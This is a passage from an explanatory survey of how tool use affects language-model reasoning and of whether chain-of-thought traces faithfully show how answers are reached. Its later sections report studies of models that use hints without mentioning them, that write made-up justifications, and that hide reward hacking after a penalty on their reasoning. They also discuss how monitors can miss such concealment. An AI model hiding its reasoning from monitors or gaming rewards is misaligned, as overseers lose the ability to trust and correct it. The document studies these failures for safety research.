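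Across eleven models and up to 32 schemas, success ranged from 0% to 97%. The newest open models, from the Qwen3.5 family, were the most robust, but two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points. Splitting functions into smaller ones usually did little harm. Merging them all into one lowered the nine open models' success by a median of 19 points. When the merged function also nested its arguments, each open model lost 19 to 73 points.

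Training on tool use doesn't automatically solve this problem. In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning kept using a tool's old name after the name changed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on several schemas and found that it improved only on the kinds of change it was trained on. With reinforcement learning, it could also handle new combinations of those changes and kept its score on the original schema. Fine-tuning on fixed examples made it worse on some other versions of the schema.

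## What do tools add to reasoning, and what do they displace?

A tool does part of the computation outside the model. A short call can replace thousands of written steps, and the result is exact if the program is correct. But a model with a tool may also leave out reasoning that the tool can't do.

### 10,000 updates in five lines

Suppose a number x starts at 1. Each update multiplies it by 7, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The first few results are 10, 73, 514 and 610. This program prints the value after 10,000 updates, which is 392:

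```python
x = 1
for step in range(10000):
    x = 7 * x + 3
    x = x % 997
print(x)
```

The program is about 40 tokens long. A model that wrote out every update, such as "7 × 514 + 3 = 3601, remainder 610", would need roughly 20 tokens for each, or 200,000 for all 10,000 updates. Raising the number of updates to ten million adds three digits to the program but makes the written trace a thousand times longer.

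The written version is also less reliable. If errors are independent, Sinha and colleagues' results on long sums imply that GPT-5 would complete 10,000 additions without an error 36% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 less than 1% of the time. The updates in this example are harder than those additions.

With a tool, the model only has to write the right program and copy the result. It can still fail at either, as some models did even when Guo and colleagues gave them an exact solver. In a preliminary test reported in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen asked four models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves.

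Some long simulations need only a short trace. Because 997 is prime, the answer here is also the remainder when 7^40 × 500 − 499 is divided by 997, which takes about seven multiplications to work out. A model that found this shortcut could do without the program. Sinha and colleagues point out that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program at all.

### What a model can reach within a token budget

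Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to prove that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach. They define a model's support for a given prompt as all the traces it could write with a probability above zero. Since a language model normally gives every token some probability, the support includes almost any text. They therefore also define the empirical support, which contains only traces whose probability is at least a threshold ε.

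Their first proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives each input a fixed but random output of m bits. A model with a tool can look up the output, while a model without one has to guess it. If the two models are otherwise identical, the probabilities of a correct trace are related by

q_text = p_tool × 2^(−m)

Suppose m is 20 and the model with the tool writes the correct trace half the time. The text-only model then writes it about once in two million attempts. For any threshold between these two probabilities, only the model with the tool has the trace in its empirical support.

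The proof depends on the oracle being random, so that no written procedure can produce its output. Real-world functions have written procedures that a model with enough tokens could follow. The theorem therefore fits a search engine, which supplies facts the model doesn't have, better than a calculator.

The second proof is more relevant to code. Lin and Xu group all traces that use the same algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is feasible if the model can carry it out within a given token budget, which includes the prompt and the tool's output. A simulation in text takes more tokens as the problem grows, but they treat the number of tokens a program takes as constant. For any budget, only the program fits once the problem is large enough. A model could write out about 800 of the updates in the example with 16,384 tokens, the limit in their experiments.

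Several assumptions matter here:

- **The data takes up little space.** One of Lin and Xu's examples is a single command that solves 1,000 linear equations. The equations have a million coefficients, which would exceed most budgets if they were in the prompt. The program is cheap only if the data is already in a file or follows a simple rule.
- **Running time is free.** A program that would take a million years to finish counts as cheap if its text is short.
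- **Both models use the same algorithm.** A text-only model may have a shorter method, like the seven multiplications.
- **The model with the tool can still do everything in text.** It could ignore the tool, but training may have made it worse at working without one.

The second theorem is about efficiency, and doesn't show that tools solve problems no written trace could. Merrill and Sabharwal's idealised transformer can simulate any Turing machine without tools if its trace is long enough.

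### The pass@k experiment

Lin and Xu tested their argument with Qwen3-8B. They trained it by reinforcement learning to use a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems, then compared it with the text-only model. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over all problems. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%. Pass@k at a high k therefore shows which problems a model can solve at all, even if rarely.

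The table shows pass@k in percent, without and with the interpreter. Omni-MATH-512 contains 512 very hard competition problems.

| Test | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 → 78.3 | 83.1 → 90.2 | 90.0 → 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 → 68.4 | 76.1 → 91.2 | 86.7 → 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 → 51.3 | 55.7 → 72.3 | 68.4 → 82.0 |

On Omni-MATH-512, one attempt with the interpreter was about as good as eight without it. With 256 attempts per problem, 15.4% of the set was solved only by the model with the interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text model. The AIME results at 256 attempts rest on differences of only two or three problems.

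The interpreter also helped on problems that are hard to solve by computation. Even in the groups of problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least solvable by a standard algorithm, pass@256 was about 9% higher with the interpreter. On one problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. It derived an equation by hand, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs.

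This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interpreter, because only one of the two models had the extra training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares search agents that all had the search tool. On one type of question, with 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, reinforcement learning made five more problems solvable and one no longer solvable. This gain is small compared with Lin and Xu's, which suggests that the interpreter itself was important in their experiment, though searching and coding may differ.

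### A tool as memory

A tool can help a model just by storing information. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models with a fixed amount of internal memory. It proves that a tool with a fixed number of possible states adds almost nothing, because a slightly larger model could do the same work internally. For example, ten extra bits of memory plus a small constant can replace a tool with 1,000 states. But if the tool is a tape of unlimited length, a model with fixed internal memory can simulate any Turing machine.

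*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model with fixed memory must eventually fail on tasks whose answers keep getting longer, even with unlimited written reasoning or a single tool call. But when Mamba, one such model, could read and write an external memory as often as it needed, it learned addition from numbers of up to five digits and could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to standard transformers, because their cache grows with the text.

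Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed numerical precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, but an agent with external memory can simulate any Turing machine. They also cite proofs that reach the opposite conclusion about fixed-size transformers under other assumptions, so the limit seems to depend on details of the design.

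Their experiment is easier to interpret. A model evaluated 1,300 expressions with 1 to 30 operators, either in one reply or as an agent. The agent chose one operation at a time and worked out its result, while the software only fetched the numbers and stored the new expression. Working as an agent raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 72.9% to 83.4%. On expressions with 30 operators, three models gained 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions the agent sometimes did worse, because each extra call was another chance to make a mistake.

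Code interpreters often provide both benefits. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes one that keeps variables and intermediate results between calls, so the model doesn't have to copy them into its text.

### Correct answers with missing steps

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied how being able to run code affects the rest of a model's reasoning. They collected 1,679 competition problems that Python helps with but can't solve alone, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without a code interpreter.

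Three measures of reasoning quality supplement the final answer, and they cover only solutions with a correct answer. Missing steps are the steps of a reference solution that don't appear in the model's solution. The win rate is how often GPT-5 chose the solution written with the interpreter over the one written without it. The step score comes from a smaller model trained to grade individual steps. All figures are percentages, and arrows show the change when the model had the interpreter.

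| Model | Correct answers | Missing steps | Win rate with interpreter | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
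| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

With the interpreter, the models on average got more answers right but gave less complete derivations. They made fewer arithmetic errors, but more errors of logic and more unjustified assumptions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia, because the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

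The pattern varied by model. The judge preferred the solutions Claude Opus 4 wrote with the interpreter to those it wrote without it, and the same was true of o4-mini by a very small margin. These two models also account for most of the average gain in accuracy, since the other five gained only 1.3 points on average and GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a higher step score with the interpreter.

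One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a program try all the pairings for a range of starting numbers. The program found the sets that start at 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are the only solutions, but a search over a limited range doesn't prove it. Gemini left out the short argument that if a set starts above 6, any two of the products add up to more than the third.

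For most models, reasoning quality fell further as the number of calls rose from 0–3 to 12 or more. The judge preferred the solutions without the interpreter more often, and more steps were missing. The length and complexity of the code didn't explain the decline. Harder problems may lead to both more calls and weaker derivations, so this doesn't prove that the calls caused it. In a separate experiment, Lin and Xu rewarded their model for running code earlier, which raised the average number of calls per problem from 1.3 to 3.3 but left its accuracy on AIME 2025 unchanged.

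### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions, identified the missing steps and classified the errors, and it was also one of the seven models under test. In a small check of the selection, two of the researchers both agreed with GPT-5 on 76% of the problems it had labelled suitable. They also read 70 solutions that the automatic measures had marked as especially suspicious, and found tool-induced myopia in 54% of them. So the measures pick out real cases, but they also flag many solutions without the problem.

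The scoring rules may favour conventional proofs. The judge had to mark down "unoriginal strategies", which could include a valid search by computer. A correct solution that differs from the reference also counts as missing steps. Even without the interpreter, almost half the reference steps were missing. The step score is a poor guide to ability, since GPT-4.1-mini got 93.0 and GPT-5 only 57.5.

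The models with the interpreter also solved more problems, probably including harder ones. If the averages cover different sets of solved problems, that difference could explain some of the decline in missing steps and step scores. It affects the direct comparisons less, but their average result is fairly close, at 47.6% against 52.4%. There is reasonable evidence of some loss of reasoning, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

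### When only the answer is wanted

A less complete derivation may not matter to someone who needs only a correct number. The interpreter raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, and a search that covers every possible case can be a full proof. The derivation matters when the search covers only some cases, when someone wants to reuse the method, or when nobody can check the answer another way. In the problem about six integers, a reader of the model's solution can't tell whether a larger set would also work.

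Models can use an interpreter and still explain their reasoning. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred its solutions to those of the ordinary interpreter version 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model to favour solutions with fuller derivations raised the preference to 58.2% and reduced missing steps from 49.9% to 46.6%, while accuracy was 27.6%, close to the original 27.0%. But the step score fell with both methods.

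### When a call is worth making

A tool helps only if the model uses what it returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) reports that models often call a tool to view part of an image and then don't use the result in their answer. Across six models and five benchmarks, most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority of well-judged attempts.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, propose three questions about each call. Does the model need help with the task? Would the tool improve the answer? Is the improvement worth the cost? They measure the value of a call as

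Δ = score with the tool − score without it

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a model that already scores 0.9 can gain at most 0.1. If resources are unlimited, the best policy is to call the tool whenever Δ is positive.

They tested seven models with web search and a calculator. In one task, the models described 500 people, places and other names from real chat logs, and a second model checked what share of their claims was correct. The table gives four models' scores in percent. The last column uses the better of the two answers for each name, though a model can't identify in advance which one that will be.

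| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides (share of names searched) | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 76 | 72 (30%) | 81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 70 | 83 | 70 (0%) | 88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 70 | 70 (100%) | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 86 | 85 (32%) | 94 |

For all seven models, searching every time worked at least as well as letting the model decide when to search, though it took more calls unless the model already searched every time. But when GPT-OSS-120B already scored above 90% on a name, searching moved its score to a lower band 32% of the time. When it scored lower, searching moved its score to a higher band 44% of the time. Over the whole task, 58% of searches left the score in the same band.

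The gap between the models' results and the best result in hindsight overstates how badly they judged when to search. Scores vary by chance, so picking the better of two answers, one with search and one without, would raise the average even if search had no effect. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which gained only one point from searching every time.

Even an exact tool can lower a model's accuracy if the model uses it badly. On GSM-Hard, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of problems and got 2% right. When Wu and colleagues allowed calls on only 20% of problems, the model got 14% right.

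The models' statements about whether they needed help were often wrong, and some models searched after indicating that they didn't need to. Like Sun and colleagues, Wu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the models' internal vectors. It predicted the need for help better than most models' own statements did. Using the classifier to choose which names to search for raised Mistral's score from 70% to 79%, but on GSM-Hard the same method lowered Mistral's score from 51% to 43%. Predicting whether a call would help was harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses the result.

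## Does the written trace show how the answer was reached?

A model can depend on its written steps and still give a misleading account of how it reached an answer. A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness matters for safety because developers use automated monitors, usually other language models, to read traces and flag signs of misbehaviour.

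### The necessity argument

Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to reveal some of its reasoning. If a task needs more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, the text must contain intermediate results that the model uses to reach its answer. If planning a sophisticated cyberattack takes that much reasoning, part of the plan has to pass through the text, where a monitor could find it.

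The architecture ensures that the text carries this information, but people may not be able to understand it. In principle, a model multiplying 47 by 36 could write "apple" for 282 and "river" for 1410, and the words would work as well as the numbers. Current models mostly use ordinary language because they learned from human text, but Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning could change this.

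Even if the argument holds, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace, so a trace could contain harmless calculations while the model works out its real aim internally. The argument also doesn't cover easy tasks, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. As a model's no-CoT time horizon grows, fewer tasks force it to write out its reasoning.

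Some practical evidence supports monitoring. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons and colleagues showed that models reveal their reasoning when a task is difficult enough to require a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues also cite cases in which misbehaving models wrote phrases such as "Let's hack", but they say it is unclear how many of these models needed to write such things and how many just tended to.

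### Hints that models used but did not mention

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models report what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or data that looked hidden and contained an answer. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a more troubling group of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. The traces that left out a hint the model had used were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space.

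Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting that if the model relied more on its written reasoning, it would also disclose hints more often. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

In a third experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their written reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. It often contained made-up justifications for the wrong answer. For example, when asked what increases the risk of cancer, a model might follow a hint towards "fish" and write a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

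These results show that a trace can leave out a decisive cause of the answer. They are weaker evidence about hard tasks because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the questions did not require a chain of thought. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no computation, so a model can do it just as well without writing about it.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Another way to test a trace is to cut it short. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, split each chain of thought into sentences. After each one, they ended the reasoning, made the model answer immediately and recorded the answer and its probability. With invented numbers, the results for 47 × 36 might look like this:

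| Last sentence kept | Forced answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1702 | 20% |
| 47 × 6 = 282 | 1702 | 25% |
| 47 × 30 = 1410 | 1692 | 95% |
| 282 + 1410 = 1692 | 1692 | 99% |
| Check: 50 × 36 = 1800, less 108 is 1692 | 1692 | 99% |

The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in probability, here the third row. The model can already do the last addition internally, so the remaining sentences don't change its answer.

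Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science questions. The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13 to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes settled on one answer and later switched to another, and traces with these switches were more than twice as long as the rest.

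To check that the early steps mattered more, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems by up to five each. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text can therefore still affect the answer. When half its numbers were wrong, the answer changed 28% of the time, even though the model had not needed that text to answer. The comparison also favours the later text somewhat. When the researchers altered the early numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later working that might have corrected the errors.

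If the later steps don't matter, a model should be able to stop sooner. Scalena and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the boundary from the model's internal vectors and ended the reasoning there. This shortened traces by up to 55%, but in one of the two settings that reached 55%, the classifier stopped too early on 16% of traces and missed the boundary on 25%. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the classifier's first signal used 39% fewer tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row used 26% fewer tokens and kept 98%. The researchers conclude that the method can save up to 35% with minimal loss.

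The method also makes checking look less useful than it is. A check that overturns an early guess usually falls before the boundary, while one that confirms the guess falls after it. But whether a check will overturn or confirm the guess isn't known until the check is done. Scalena and colleagues caution that later steps may have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal. They also studied only problems where written reasoning made a large difference, so their results support the view that the early part of a trace can be essential.

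### Which steps change the outcome

Cutting a trace shows when an answer becomes available, but not which steps made it likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model from each point in its trace 50 times. They calculated how often it reached its original answer and defined the importance of a step as

advantage = chance of the same answer after the step − chance before it

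They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it raised or lowered the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look almost equally important but had different effects on its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which made no difference to that chance. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

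Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. These AI judges did better than chance, and larger ones did better than small ones, but all fell far short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Training judges for the task helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, the share that really were consequential was:

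| Solution's final answer | Trained judges | Approximate best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

Part of the success on wrong answers may come from an easy clue, since models often produced a wrong answer suddenly in the last step. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show how well a mathematician would do.

Almost every response to the hard AIME problems had at least one consequential step, but fewer responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH-500 problems did. Du and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning is largely unnecessary on easy problems.

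Their measure doesn't support that conclusion, because a restarted model can still write out its steps. If a model always multiplies 47 by 36 correctly when it writes partial products, its chance of reaching 1692 is 100% before it starts, so every step has an advantage of zero. Yet it might fail if it had to answer at once. Du and colleagues give a similar example with a logical expression and accept that a step can be logically necessary and still score zero. A low score shows that the outcome was predictable, not that the model could have answered without the text, which Scalena and colleagues tested by forcing answers.

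The same caution applies to Du and colleagues' finding about stronger models. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They describe the problems in these cases as effectively solved before the response begins, but the model may still have needed to write out the solution. The study used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and only the smallest had thinking mode on.

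Du and colleagues also added a hint to 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. The share of responses containing a consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model followed the hint 95% of the time. The hint had largely settled the answer before the model wrote anything. This would be true even if the model mentioned the hint in its trace, so a trace can accurately report an influence even when the model doesn't make its decision there.

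### Comparing the text with the network

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to look for the correct answer inside the network while the model was still writing. They counted the model as committed once that answer had a probability above 30%, then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps.

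The researchers classified 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the internal signal hardly changes while the model keeps writing. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This agrees with the finding that models often continue writing after they have reached an answer.

However, the measure may exaggerate how often this happens. It treats the text as having reached the answer as soon as the answer appears, even if the model mentions it only as one possibility. A mismatch can also mean that the answer is in the text but the internal signal is still weak. In 85% of cases, confabulated steps occurred even though the internal signal had not locked onto the answer at least two steps before the text stated it, so many of these steps may be unrelated to an early decision.

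Li and colleagues found that the internal signal can affect the answer. When they removed the part of the internal vectors that pointed towards the correct answer, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 switched between right and wrong answers in up to 55% of cases on ProsQA, a planning test. This was the largest effect among several settings, each tested on only 20 questions.

They also found that the text and the internal signal agreed less on tests where a chain of thought improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42), which seems to conflict with the idea that traces are most informative when models need them. But the correlation depended heavily on ProsQA, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant. Agreement in timing also doesn't measure how useful a trace is, because a model may need the first few sentences to find the answer and then take many more to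 state it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can change what models write about their behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

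- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure is a fair measure of how many hacks there were, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would have been 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

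The model could easily drop these words because a model rarely needs to announce a shortcut in order to take it. At the end of training, it still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so a monitor would have been of some use. But anyone who judged the training by the wording alone would have thought hacking had fallen, when it had probably risen.

Korbak and colleagues had warned of this risk in 2025, and of less direct ones. Rewarding pleasant final answers could also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Over several training runs, developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks could end up favouring models whose hacks the monitor misses.

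Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that an explicit training objective improved monitoring in several settings, including for models whose traces had become less useful, and that some of the gain came with greater faithfulness. It is not yet known whether the improvement would last through further training or withstand a model's attempts to evade monitoring. The paper distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the trace lacks the relevant information, the trace is hard to understand, or the monitor misreads clear text. In the silent hacks in Google's run, the trace lacks the information, so a better monitor can't recover it from the text.

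### How much difficulty explains

Task difficulty explains why the trace is essential in some experiments and hardly matters in others. Accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues erased the reasoning on competition mathematics, and altering early numbers on AIME problems often changed the answer. Anthropic's multiple-choice questions didn't require written steps, so it is less surprising that those traces left out something important.

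But Anthropic also found that faithfulness was lower on harder questions. This is compatible with the necessity argument, which depends on how much serial computation the model's actual route to the answer requires. A question may be hard because it calls for obscure knowledge, and a model that doesn't know the answer can simply copy the hint. A shortcut can also make a hard programming task easy, although finding the shortcut may take enough reasoning to leave signs in the text.

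Scalena and colleagues found that the point at which a model settles on its answer depends more on the model than on the test, which suggests that training influences how long a model keeps writing after that point. They note that another 2026 study, by Boppana and colleagues, found more of this surplus reasoning on easier tasks, so difficulty probably has some effect.

A written trace can be incomplete even when the task is too hard for a model to do without writing. The model has to write down the intermediate results it can't otherwise carry forward, but it doesn't have to write down why it chose the goal. A monitor is therefore more likely to catch a long, complicated plan than a simple motive behind a plan that looks ordinary.
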